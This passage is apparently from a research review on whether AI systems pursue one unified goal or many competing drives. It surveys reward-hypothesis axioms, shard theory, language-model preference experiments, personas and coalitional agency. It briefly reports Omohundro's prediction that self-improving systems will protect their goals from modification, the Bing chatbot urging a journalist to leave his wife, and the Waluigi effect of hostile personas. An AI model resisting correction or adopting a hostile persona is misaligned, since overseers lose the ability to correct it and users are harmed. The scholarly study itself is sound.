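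Silver and his colleagues make a claim about how intelligence arises, whereas Sutton's older *reward hypothesis* is about goals. It says that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which goals it fits, rather than accepting or rejecting it. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of everything an agent observes and does) and over gambles between histories.

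If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a suitable reward always exists. We can set the reward for each step equal to the increase in utility that the step brings. But this may depend on everything that happened before, so the agent or its designer would need a complete memory. Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, and they prove that preferences satisfy all five if and only if they fit a utility function of the form

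u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest)

Here r is the reward for the step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. Under the new axiom, adding the same first step to two histories can shrink the difference in their value but cannot reverse it.

Some ordinary goals fail this condition. Suppose a museum wants its robot guard to patrol the east wing and the west wing once each, in either order. The reward for patrolling the west wing would have to be higher than the reward for the east wing if the robot has just patrolled east, and lower if it has just patrolled west. That is impossible if the reward depends only on the latest patrol. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, and gives efficient methods for checking whether a particular task is one of them. The museum could solve its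 problem by letting the reward depend on a record of which wing the robot has already patrolled, much as Pitis's procrastinator has to remember how many days have passed.

A memory doesn't help if a goal violates one of the other axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a robot taxi must earn as much as possible while averaging no more than 10 units of energy per trip. The back roads earn £20 and use 10 units. The motorway earns £30 but uses 12, so the taxi takes the back roads. Now suppose that, whichever route the taxi plans to take, the passenger has an even chance of cancelling, and a cancelled trip earns nothing and uses 2 units.

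| Route | Average earnings | Average energy used |
|---|---|---|
| Back roads | £10 | 6 |
| Motorway | £15 | 7 |

Both routes are now within the limit, so the taxi plans to take the motorway. This reversal violates independence, because the risk of a cancellation is the same for both routes. If the owner replaced the limit with a penalty for energy use, the taxi would have a single reward and its choice would no longer depend on cancellations. But with the wrong penalty, it could use more energy than the owner allowed.

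Designers who want one objective to take absolute priority over another give up continuity, because no gain in the less important objective can make up for any loss in the more important one. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* relaxes this priority by letting the agent sacrifice a small, fixed amount of the more important objective. It transforms the modules' rewards so that an arbitrator can still add up their values while respecting the priorities.

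Bowling and colleagues cite a proof that rewards with several dimensions can express more goals than a single reward can, but they point out that the additional goals all violate at least one axiom. Anyone who thinks the axioms are requirements of rationality has a reason to reject those goals, though someone who finds the taxi owner's energy limit sensible may doubt the axioms instead.

Completeness is the axiom that matters most for agents that can't compare some of their options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that if we accept the reward hypothesis, we can't use rewards to express goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. Examples are the preferential gaps that Thornley wants AI systems to have between earlier and later shutdown, which neither a single reward function nor a utility function can represent. A designer might still train a system to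 have such a gap by rewarding it in some other way, since the reward used in training need not describe what the trained system prefers.

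## Whether trained AI systems have one goal or many

If the reward used in training needn't describe what the trained system prefers, its designer has to find another way to learn what it pursues. One prediction is that capable systems will move towards a single utility function, because internal conflict wastes resources. Another is that training leaves a system with many drives, which respond to different situations and have to compete or bargain. Most of the recent evidence comes from large language models, programs that learn to predict text and then usually get further training in answering questions and following instructions.

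### Pressure towards one utility function

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the first prediction. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improving systems converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, he argues roughly as follows.

1. A system with a goal has a strong reason to improve its own program, because it will benefit from the improvement for the rest of its existence.
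2. A change that altered its goal by accident would do lasting damage, so the system will first work out exactly what it wants. If it plays both chess and draughts, it has to decide how much each game matters.
3. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources for nothing, for example to a money pump.
4. Competitors and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that somebody is exploiting. A system that can inspect its own program can look for all of them, and will remove any that are cheap enough to fix.

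Omohundro adds that an agent made of many components is often irrational as a whole because two or more of its rational parts conflict. Suppose a household robot has one part that wants the windows open and another that wants them shut, and the two take turns controlling it. The robot will spend the day opening and shutting the windows, although both parts would rather save the battery. If the robot could rewrite itself, it might decide to open the windows whenever the room is above 20 degrees.

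The third step is too strong, since an agent with preferential gaps may avoid sure losses by planning ahead. Even a system that acts as if it had one utility function could have many parts inside it.

It is also unclear which utility function the robot should end up with. Both parts gain if they stop wasting the battery, but each gains more from an agreement that favours itself. Omohundro (2008) expects almost all self-improving systems to protect their utility functions from modification. If that is true of the robot's parts, each has a reason to block a merger on bad terms. The contract argument for merging assumes that negotiations don't break down. Omohundro could reply that the more resources the robot controls, the more its parts lose by failing to agree. But that makes an agreement likely only if neither part has a good chance of taking over the controls alone.

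### Many drives from one reward

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, makes the second prediction. It starts from the idea that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. In one example, a baby tastes some juice, and the taste strengthens whatever made her reach for it, so she is more likely to reach for juice the next time she sees some. Pope and Turner call a learned influence of this kind a *shard*. Other rewards in other circumstances produce other shards, and each is active only when something triggers it.

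A shard begins as a drive. As the child learns to plan, her shards start to influence her plans as well as her movements, and she is more likely to choose a plan that several shards favour. For example, she might ask to visit her grandmother because the visit offers both good company and juice. Pope and Turner describe this as a kind of bargaining, and at this stage the shards look more like subagents than drives.

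Shard theory assumes that rewards strengthen particular computations, which need not make the system want reward, and that these computations stay tied to the circumstances in which they earned reward. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because a system that meets thousands of different tasks in training could learn a general habit of working out what earns reward and doing that, instead of a separate habit for each task. The general habit would also cover new tasks. The system presumably learns whichever is easier to reach by small changes to the network, and nobody can tell which that is from the argument alone. Shards that can plan might also bargain with each other until they act as a single agent.

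In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer, Turner and others examined a small neural network that steered a simulated mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and his colleagues found eleven channels in the network, each a grid of numbers laid out like a map, that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing these numbers they could partly control where the mouse went, and could make it ignore the cheese. They also found that the mouse was more likely to take the cheese if it was close to the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Both the number of steps and the straight-line distance mattered, even though the mouse couldn't walk through walls.

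This is better evidence for separate parts than the mouse's behaviour alone, because the researchers disrupted one aim and left the other largely intact, much as brain damage can remove thirst without affecting judgement. But nobody observed the parts bargaining with each other. A single utility function that valued both the cheese and the corner, and weighted some drawbacks oddly, might predict the mouse's route just as well.

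### Specialists that share a mind

A system with merged aims might still have to divide its processing. Kaj Sotala, who has written a series of essays about minds as collections of subagents, argues that any realistic mind will contain them. A part that works out how to build microscopic machines and a part that works out what other people are thinking can share some knowledge, but each is more efficient if it specialises. Physical limits also restrict how much information a mind can bring together in one place. One hypothesis about the human brain is that memory networks have to take turns sending information through a few narrow connections to the neurons that weigh the evidence. A mind that thinks in parallel avoids some of this waiting.

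The specialized parts of an AI system need not have different goals. A biologist who uses a program to predict a protein's shape is still one agent with a tool. Similarly, an AI system could have a central planner that has the goal and assigns tasks so small that the parts doing them need no goals of their own.

Sotala's reply is about the mechanism that divides time and processing power among the specialists. Suppose it gives most of these resources to the part that designs tiny machines, and this part keeps refining its theories long after they have stopped being useful. The other parts can't stop it unless they can change the allocation, but if they can, each has a reason to seize and keep control of it.

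That last step holds only if each part prioritises its own task over the goal of the whole, which depends on training. Modules with separate rewards would have an incentive to compete for processing time, while a part rewarded only when the whole system succeeded would gain by giving up its share. Sotala thinks that an AI trained for one goal might have few of the incentives that make people inconsistent, and that AI systems could become far more unified than any human. He also accepts that people and organisations mostly act as if they had unified goals. His disagreement with Omohundro is therefore largely about how much work it takes to unify a mind, and whether the first powerful AI systems will be unified.

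### Fitting one ranking to a model's choices

The best-known evidence for the first prediction comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put each question in both orders and repeated it to get a probability for each choice. Finally they gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the following formula matched the answers as closely as possible:

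P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has an average utility of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

This worked better in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of them. Larger models also valued lotteries at closer to their expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

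A single ranking summarises the answers of large models fairly well, but this doesn't show that a single mechanism produces them. A model that always picked the option with the longer description would never have circular preferences either. Averaging over the two orders in which the options are presented also hides one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all the options.

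Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and it predicted better in larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about the ranking. To show that the model uses this information when it chooses, they would have had to change the activity and see whether the choices changed, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese.

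A ranking that is consistent at one moment may also change over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered OpenAI's GPT-4o $1,000 immediately or various sums one to sixty months later, and its choices closely fit a hyperbolic discount curve. If the same curve applied at every date, GPT-4o would switch its choice as rewards drew near, like the woman who wants to wait for 10 units until she can have 6 at once. The experiment didn't test this, because it always offered one reward immediately.

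Later studies had mixed results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) measured how models choose between portfolios. On its index of transitivity, where 1 means no cycles, OpenAI's frontier models and Llama 3.1 70B scored 1, while Qwen 3 8B scored lowest, at 0.957. But models didn't always treat identical portfolios alike, and in one test, irrelevant alternatives changed their choices.

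*Incoherent Values?* (June 2026) varied the statements that models compared and checked whether their preferences moved in the right direction. For example, a model that would rather save ten lives than receive a prize shouldn't prefer the same prize to saving twenty. Current models were substantially less coherent on these tests than earlier work had suggested. A model can do poorly on them and still have very few cycles in its preferences, because most pairs in a long and varied list are far apart. It can order those pairs correctly and still make mistakes about options that differ only in degree.

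### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o pairs drawn from the eleven countries in that study, once on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side and once on a five-point scale with a neutral option. On the four-point scale, some countries ranked above others, as in the earlier study. When the neutral option was available, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

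That answer could mean that GPT-4o is indifferent, that it has a preferential gap, or that it learned in training to avoid the subject. Sweetening one option, say from ten lives to eleven, would help distinguish the first two. The forced choices may reflect a real tendency that is hidden when a neutral option is available, or they may only break a tie through an accident of wording. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny favouring one country's people if asked outright.

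Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Reversing the order of the answers to a survey question, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In another test, the models rated pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating changed the results significantly for three of the six values. In these tests, the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so random sampling can't explain the shifts.

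Changing the task can affect a model's choices more than changing the wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sometimes they asked a bare question, such as which of two countries has the more interesting culture. Other times they had the model choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They compared every pair of these five settings for each of six questions about countries.

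| Model | Comparisons with a significant difference, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 |

Claude's answers changed even on which country has the higher life expectancy. In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes, the broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. For example, a model that treats ten units of one good as worth one unit of another in an essay might put the figure at about 25, or at 4, in a video script.

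Shard theory predicts that preferences will depend on context in this way. But a ghostwriter also expresses different opinions in a school essay and a video script, and she may have the single aim of giving each client suitable text. We could describe a model with one utility function that covers both the outcome and the kind of text, but if we add an entry for every context, the function soon becomes a list of what the model does. One possible test is to have models act while they work on different kinds of text, for example by dividing a budget between two countries. A model with only the ghostwriter's aim would have no reason to divide the money differently when the kind of text changes.

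### Noise or several orderings

Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. It may have one ranking and make random mistakes, or it may have several rankings and switch between them. In September 2026, Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this on seven models with publicly downloadable weights in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Each model compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

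If a model has a single ranking and makes random mistakes that are independent of one another, then a model that chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time should choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that, in nearly every combination of model and task, the answers broke this rule by more than independent noise could explain, and the violations remained when they kept the wording and order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

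Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer begins with a lottery. The lottery picks one of several orderings, and the answer follows that ordering, with some noise. This often predicted new answers better than a single ordering did. To measure how many orderings a model needs, they used

effective number = e^(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ)

where πₖ is the probability of drawing ordering k. Two equally likely orderings count as 2, while two with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4. Four of the seven models came out as follows.

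| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

(The fits for OLMo's jokes and Qwen's half-lives were unreliable, and in tests on artificial data the method became less accurate with five orderings.)

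OLMo needed more orderings for the populations of cities than for matters of life and death. This is no reason to think it contains five agents with different aims about city size, because it may sometimes judge by a city's fame and sometimes by a partly remembered population figure. An ordering in this sense needn't express a value, and Chawla and colleagues say they are making no claim about mechanism. Their lottery also doesn't allow for bargaining, because only one ordering determines each answer.

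The paper mentions two other possible sources of cycles but doesn't test them. The random errors may be correlated, or the model may compare different pairs on different criteria. For example, a chooser who goes by age when two people differ greatly in age, and by profession otherwise, can produce cycles without having a second ranking.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, found more support for a single ranking. It gave five models twelve sets of choices each. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted one ranking of moral principles. Only 13 sets fitted a rival account in which the value of each principle varies at random. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one ranking, six of them decisively. DeepSeek's choices fitted one ranking in nine sets, but never decisively. No model was consistent in all twelve sets,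 so a forecaster who relied on a single ranking would still make wrong predictions in some of them.

### One actor, many characters

Perhaps we should ascribe goals to the characters a language model simulates, rather than to the whole model or a drive within it. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer known as Janus, describes a language model as a simulator of characters. People with very different aims write the text on the internet, so a model trained on it must learn to continue text written with any of those aims. Further training makes one character, a helpful assistant, appear most of the time, though users have often brought out others.

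A character of this kind, or *persona*, has a whole set of beliefs and aims, unlike a shard. Each persona might fit the unitary model well even if the language model that produces them all does not. Personas also needn't compete, since the conversation so far usually determines which one appears and so fills the role of arbitrator.

Trhlik and colleagues cite several studies in which assigning a persona reliably changed the values a model expressed. However, models can be poor at imitating people. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer survey questions as people from fifteen countries would. With a prompt taken from earlier research, the models' answers differed from human answers, on average, about six times as much as the answers of people in different countries differed from one another. A prompt that the researchers had optimised on real answers reduced this to about twice as much.

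The persona account would gain support if a model's choices were consistent within each persona and differed between personas, and if the same personas appeared in unrelated tasks. The orderings that Chawla and colleagues found don't obviously fit this pattern. One ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices about whom a car should hit, but describing its choices about jokes took about three. If these orderings were personas, the three that ranked jokes differently would all have to make the same choices about whom to sacrifice.

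### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

All these tests ask for short answers, but a system that works alone for hours may behave differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how models fail as tasks get longer. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose one clock is always ten minutes slow, and another is ten minutes slow half the time and ten minutes fast the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first clock's error is all bias, because it is the same every time, while the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first clock and 1 for the second. They reason that a system competently pursuing the wrong goal would make consistent errors, as the first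 clock does.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The share of variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers that used more reasoning than usual were much less consistent, though about equally accurate. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of variance on easy questions. On the hardest questions the share stayed the same or rose with size, but the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

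The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this tells us little about incoherence in the ordinary sense. By the paper's measure, a model that is almost never wrong counts as highly incoherent if its rare errors vary, and a rock counts as perfectly coherent. He adds that in Gemma 3, another family of models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. Someone replying from the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

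The measure implies little about the number of goals. Answers may vary because of noise, because different personas appear, or because the model tries different routes to the same end. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure mixes failures with different causes and remedies. A large share of bias doesn't imply a single goal either, since competing parts that always reached the same bad compromise would make the same mistake every time.

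The experiments show one repair that a self-improving system might make, though they don't test Omohundro's prediction directly, because it is about systems that can rewrite themselves. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. Omohundro would expect a self-improving system to add some such correction if it took few enough resources. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help too, but they point out that averaging is often impractical outside a test, because a system that has acted in the world usually can't return to the same starting point and try again.

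## Theories in which agents are made of agents

The experiments on language models leave open whether each model is one agent or several. It could be both, like a company and its departments. Yet most theories describe only the whole or only the parts, or describe the two in different terms. Some researchers are looking for a theory that describes both in the same way, so that any part could have parts of its own.

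### Kulveit's case for hierarchical agency

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, calls this arrangement *hierarchical agency*. His essay *Hierarchical Agency* is an edited conversation in which he explains the idea to the language model Claude. He uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide what counts as an agent, and is interested in systems where the stance is useful for both the whole and its parts. A company is such a system, but a crowd in a shopping centre presumably isn't, because attributing a goal to the crowd wouldn't help us predict its behaviour.

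He compares the subject to the study of conflict before game theory. Generals and gamblers knew a lot about threats and cooperation, but few people would have expected mathematics to help. He wants a similar breakthrough for this subject and sets three requirements. The whole and its parts must be mathematical objects of the same type, those objects must have something like aims, and the theory must be able to describe real situations, such as a whole that gains agency by reducing its parts' agency.

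In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit explains why existing theories fall short. In social choice theory, several voters produce a decision rather than another voter. Cartesian frames have options but no aims, so they can't represent a company's wish that its employees were more loyal. A market and its traders influence each other, but Kulveit thinks that bids and prices allow too few kinds of interaction.

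Members of a cult lose some of their agency to the group, but they approve of what they are doing, and their utility functions have come to match the cult's. If we judge only by those utility functions, nothing has gone wrong. A good family, by contrast, leaves its members better able to pursue their own aims. Kulveit hopes his own desires, which include reducing the risks from AI and drinking good tea, are related like the members of a good family. He would like a theory that could define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

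Kulveit thinks the gap matters for AI because people give AI systems conflicting instructions without saying how to combine them. Almost any behaviour then agrees with somebody's wishes. For example, in early conversations, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that his marriage was empty and that he should leave his wife. Kulveit doesn't dispute that this was a failure, but the chatbot did satisfy some of the wishes involved, since Microsoft had asked for an engaging chatbot and the journalist got a famous article.

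Kulveit admits that he doesn't have the theory, and calls the search for it a moonshot. A reviewer of his essay suggested a test for whether a group has an aim of its own. A decision counts as intended if some beliefs and utilities would make it the single best option. Suppose that two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each player's toss could be intended, for example if she wants to match the other player and believes that he will thwart any definite choice she makes. The pair's joint decision could not be intended, because it gives an equal chance of four results and no utility function ranks that gamble above the best of the four, so by this test the two agents don't form a larger one.

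### Ngo's coalitional agency

In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposes treating an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests. One subagent aims to make the agent's goals more systematic, and it bargains with the others over how they change.

Ngo imagines a medieval man who wants above all to get his soul into heaven, and then learns that neither exists. If his goal couldn't change, he would have to keep working out what would be best if heaven existed. It would be more sensible to replace the goal with something similar, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. Ngo thinks older goals can keep some influence in this way even after cleverer ones join the coalition, as his own childhood goals still do.

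Ngo calls the idea speculative and says it is unclear what would make the bargains binding. A later self may find that her younger self, knowing less, made a promise that is against her interests to keep. Ngo suggests that if she breaks it, she has less reason to expect her future selves to keep her own promises. One question he wants to answer is whether this is enough to hold a coalition together.

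Ngo later compared his approach with two established theories, expected utility and active inference. He objects that expected utility theory separates beliefs from goals, although people express both using the same concepts and may change both when they learn a new concept. People also follow habits they learned by trial and error, often without knowing why the habits work.

Like the economist Peter Diamond, he also objects that Harsanyi's weighted sum can't account for fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice's utility has more weight, she gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so even the smallest bribe could decide who does.

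One reply is that Alice should be happy with an agent that gives all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, because she will get more cake on average. Ngo answers that both parties would then have a reason to lie about the costs, and that either would have a reason to break the agreement on learning that they would get no more cake. He therefore looks for *incentive-compatible* procedures, in which each party does best by following the rules. His example is having one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece.

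Active inference avoids the first objection, since it describes beliefs and goals in the same terms. But it assumes that an agent's parts cooperate with each other and that the agent is strategic only towards other agents. Ngo thinks the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal in the same agent, so any goal that can learn will learn to win such conflicts.

In his own design, the subagents use a different procedure for each of three tasks. They form beliefs by betting in a prediction market on what will happen, and the prices serve as the whole agent's beliefs. The usual alternative is to average their predictions, giving confident ones more weight, but then a subagent might gain influence by exaggerating its confidence.

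The subagents choose actions by auction. A subagent can profit by predicting one step of a plan, but it needs control of every step to carry the plan out. So the subagents bid for the right to carry out a whole plan, and the winner receives the reward the plan earns. A subagent has no reason to bid more than it expects to receive.

The subagents vote on values, because no later observation could settle a bet about them. Ngo favours a random ballot, in which each subagent names an option and the agent follows one ballot drawn at random. Suppose two subagents with equal votes each value their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If they vote for their favourites, each gets 0.5 on average, so both gain by agreeing to vote for the compromise. However, a subagent can extract more concessions by starting from an extreme position.

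Ngo conjectures that utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions together would often arrive at something like this design. He sees some support in Critch's proof, where Alice and Bob in effect bet their influence on their predictions. But he has not proved the conjecture, and describes the work as vague and tentative.

### A whole that multiplies its parts

One narrower question does have exact answers: when does every part gain by belonging to a whole? Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent every agent, whole or part, by a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. An agent's utility for an outcome o is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome:

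Wᵢ(o) = ln Pᵢ(o)

The agent therefore values an outcome more the more likely it considers it. The whole is the *logarithmic pool* of its parts, which is a weighted geometric mean:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the whole agent's utility is a weighted sum of its parts' utilities, plus a constant.

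Lee and colleagues chose logarithms because training teaches a language model to give a high log probability to the text in its training data. Most language models also end by calculating a score for each possible output and turning the scores into probabilities. If each score is a sum of contributions from several components, the model is already pooling those components logarithmically.

This theory meets Kulveit's requirement that the whole be the same type of object as its parts. It also works at several levels, because we can replace any part with smaller parts that pool to it and split its weight without changing the whole.

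To find out whether a part gains, we compare its average utility under the whole's distribution with its average utility under its own. The difference is its *welfare gap*:

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) ln Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) ln Pᵢ(o)

Suppose the late riser's evening part gives a probability of 0.8 to running and 0.2 to sleeping, while his morning part gives 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights, the geometric means are

run: √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.566

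sleep: √(0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.346

We divide both by their sum and find that he runs on 62 per cent of mornings. With only two outcomes, the welfare gap simplifies to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

where x is the whole's probability of running and xᵢ is the part's. The two gaps are

evening part: (0.62 − 0.8) × ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ −0.25

morning part: (0.62 − 0.4) × ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.09

Both parts lose. The evening part gets fewer runs than it would by itself, and the morning part gets less sleep.

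One part loses even if both prefer running. If their probabilities of running are 0.8 and 0.6, the whole runs 71 per cent of the time. The less keen part gains about 0.04, but the keener one loses about 0.12. Lee and colleagues prove that when two parts with different distributions face only two outcomes, no choice of weights lets one gain without the other losing.

### Why a shared favourite helps

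Every part can gain when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose the man can also have breakfast with his brother on Sundays, and both parts strongly favour this.

| | Breakfast | Run | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening part | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Morning part | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Whole, with equal weights | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Evening part's utility | −0.11 | −2.66 | −3.51 |

The probability of running is about 0.024 lower than when the evening part acts alone. About 0.016 of the difference goes to sleeping, which the evening part likes only slightly less than running, and about 0.008 goes to breakfast, which it likes much more. Its welfare gap is about +0.006, and by symmetry so is the morning part's. Each part lowers the probability of the other's second choice, and some of that probability goes to breakfast, which both like best.

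If the parts had different favourites, pooling would leave them much worse off. With distributions of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), each loses about 1.3. Lee and colleagues prove that some groups of agents are incompatible in this way whatever positive weights we give them. In their general proof that everyone can gain, all the parts consider the same "default" outcome nearly certain.

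An ordinary average doesn't produce a shared gain even when there is a shared favourite. Averaging the man's two Sunday distributions gives (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and each part loses about 0.017. To prove that this always happens, Lee and colleagues rewrite the welfare gap as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. KL is the same distance between distributions that active inference calls risk, and it is never negative. A part gains only if its entropy exceeds the whole's by more than this distance. But the entropy of an average of different distributions is higher than the average of their entropies, so at least one part must lose.

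Lee and colleagues compare ordinary averaging to picking a dictator at random and letting him act according to his own distribution. Ngo's random ballot can do better, because each part votes for a single option. Both of the man's Sunday parts would vote for breakfast, so he would have it every Sunday, and both would gain more than they do from logarithmic pooling.

How much a part gains from pooling depends on what it would do alone. The theory assumes that it would act at random, in proportion to its own probabilities. The evening part would then have breakfast on 90 per cent of Sundays, for an average utility of −0.39. In the whole, its average is −0.38, because pooling in this example makes the behaviour a little less random. If the evening part maximised expected utility instead, it would have breakfast every Sunday and get −0.11 without pooling.

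A part may also gain while its own parts lose. Suppose the evening part has two equally weighted parts, one that hates sleeping in, (0.927, 0.072, 0.001), and one that likes sleep as much as breakfast, (0.48, 0.04, 0.48). They pool to (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), so the man's behaviour on Sundays doesn't change. But in the whole, one of these smaller parts loses about 0.24 and the other about 0.02. These losses would be overlooked in a theory that judged a coalition only by whether its immediate members gained.

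### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the *Waluigi effect*, in which training a language model to be helpful makes it easier for users to bring out a hostile character. The effect is named after the villainous counterpart of the Nintendo character Luigi. In the theory, Luigi and Waluigi are parts of the model, each with its own distribution, and Waluigi's utilities tend to be low where Luigi's are high.

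Suppose a trainer increases Luigi's weight but keeps the model's overall behaviour almost the same. If she doesn't reduce the weights of other parts that resemble Luigi, the weight on parts opposed to Luigi, such as Waluigi, must rise to cancel the change. This follows largely from the requirement that behaviour stay nearly the same. Trainers often limit how far a model may move from its earlier version, to preserve its abilities, but a trainer who allowed a larger change wouldn't need a stronger Waluigi.

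Lee and colleagues also claim that deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing him is better than only strengthening Luigi. They prove that this reduces the probability of bad outcomes more for the same small change in the model's distribution. The proof uses an approximation that holds only for small changes.

They didn't test this on a real language model. They describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline and say that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" needn't correspond to any identifiable persona or circuit. A trainer who wanted to use the method would have to find a component that behaved like Waluigi and make sure she had suppressed it, since a failed attempt might make the model more hostile.

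### Does predicting an outcome mean favouring it?

All of these results assume that an agent favours what it considers likely. This is wrong for many human beliefs. For example, a man can be 90 per cent sure that it will rain on his picnic and still hope that it doesn't.

The way language models learn doesn't fully justify the assumption either. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to text that somebody has already written. Similarly, a weather forecaster rewarded for giving a high probability to rain on the days when it rains would learn to predict rain but would have no reason to want it.

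The assumption is more plausible once a model starts generating text. Its probabilities then determine what it does, so they show its preferences in the economists' sense. But treating the logarithm of a probability as a utility assumes that the model is noisily rational, so any mistake it made repeatedly would look like a preference.

Active inference can distinguish goals from other expectations. Kulveit tells Filan that a system that only reduced its prediction errors would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. To want anything in particular, it needs some expectations that don't change when the evidence contradicts them. If a man's body is colder than his brain expects, his brain doesn't learn to expect a lower temperature, so the error persists until he puts on a sweater. After a few winters, he also expects to wear a jacket outside in the cold, which makes him pick one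 up at the door.

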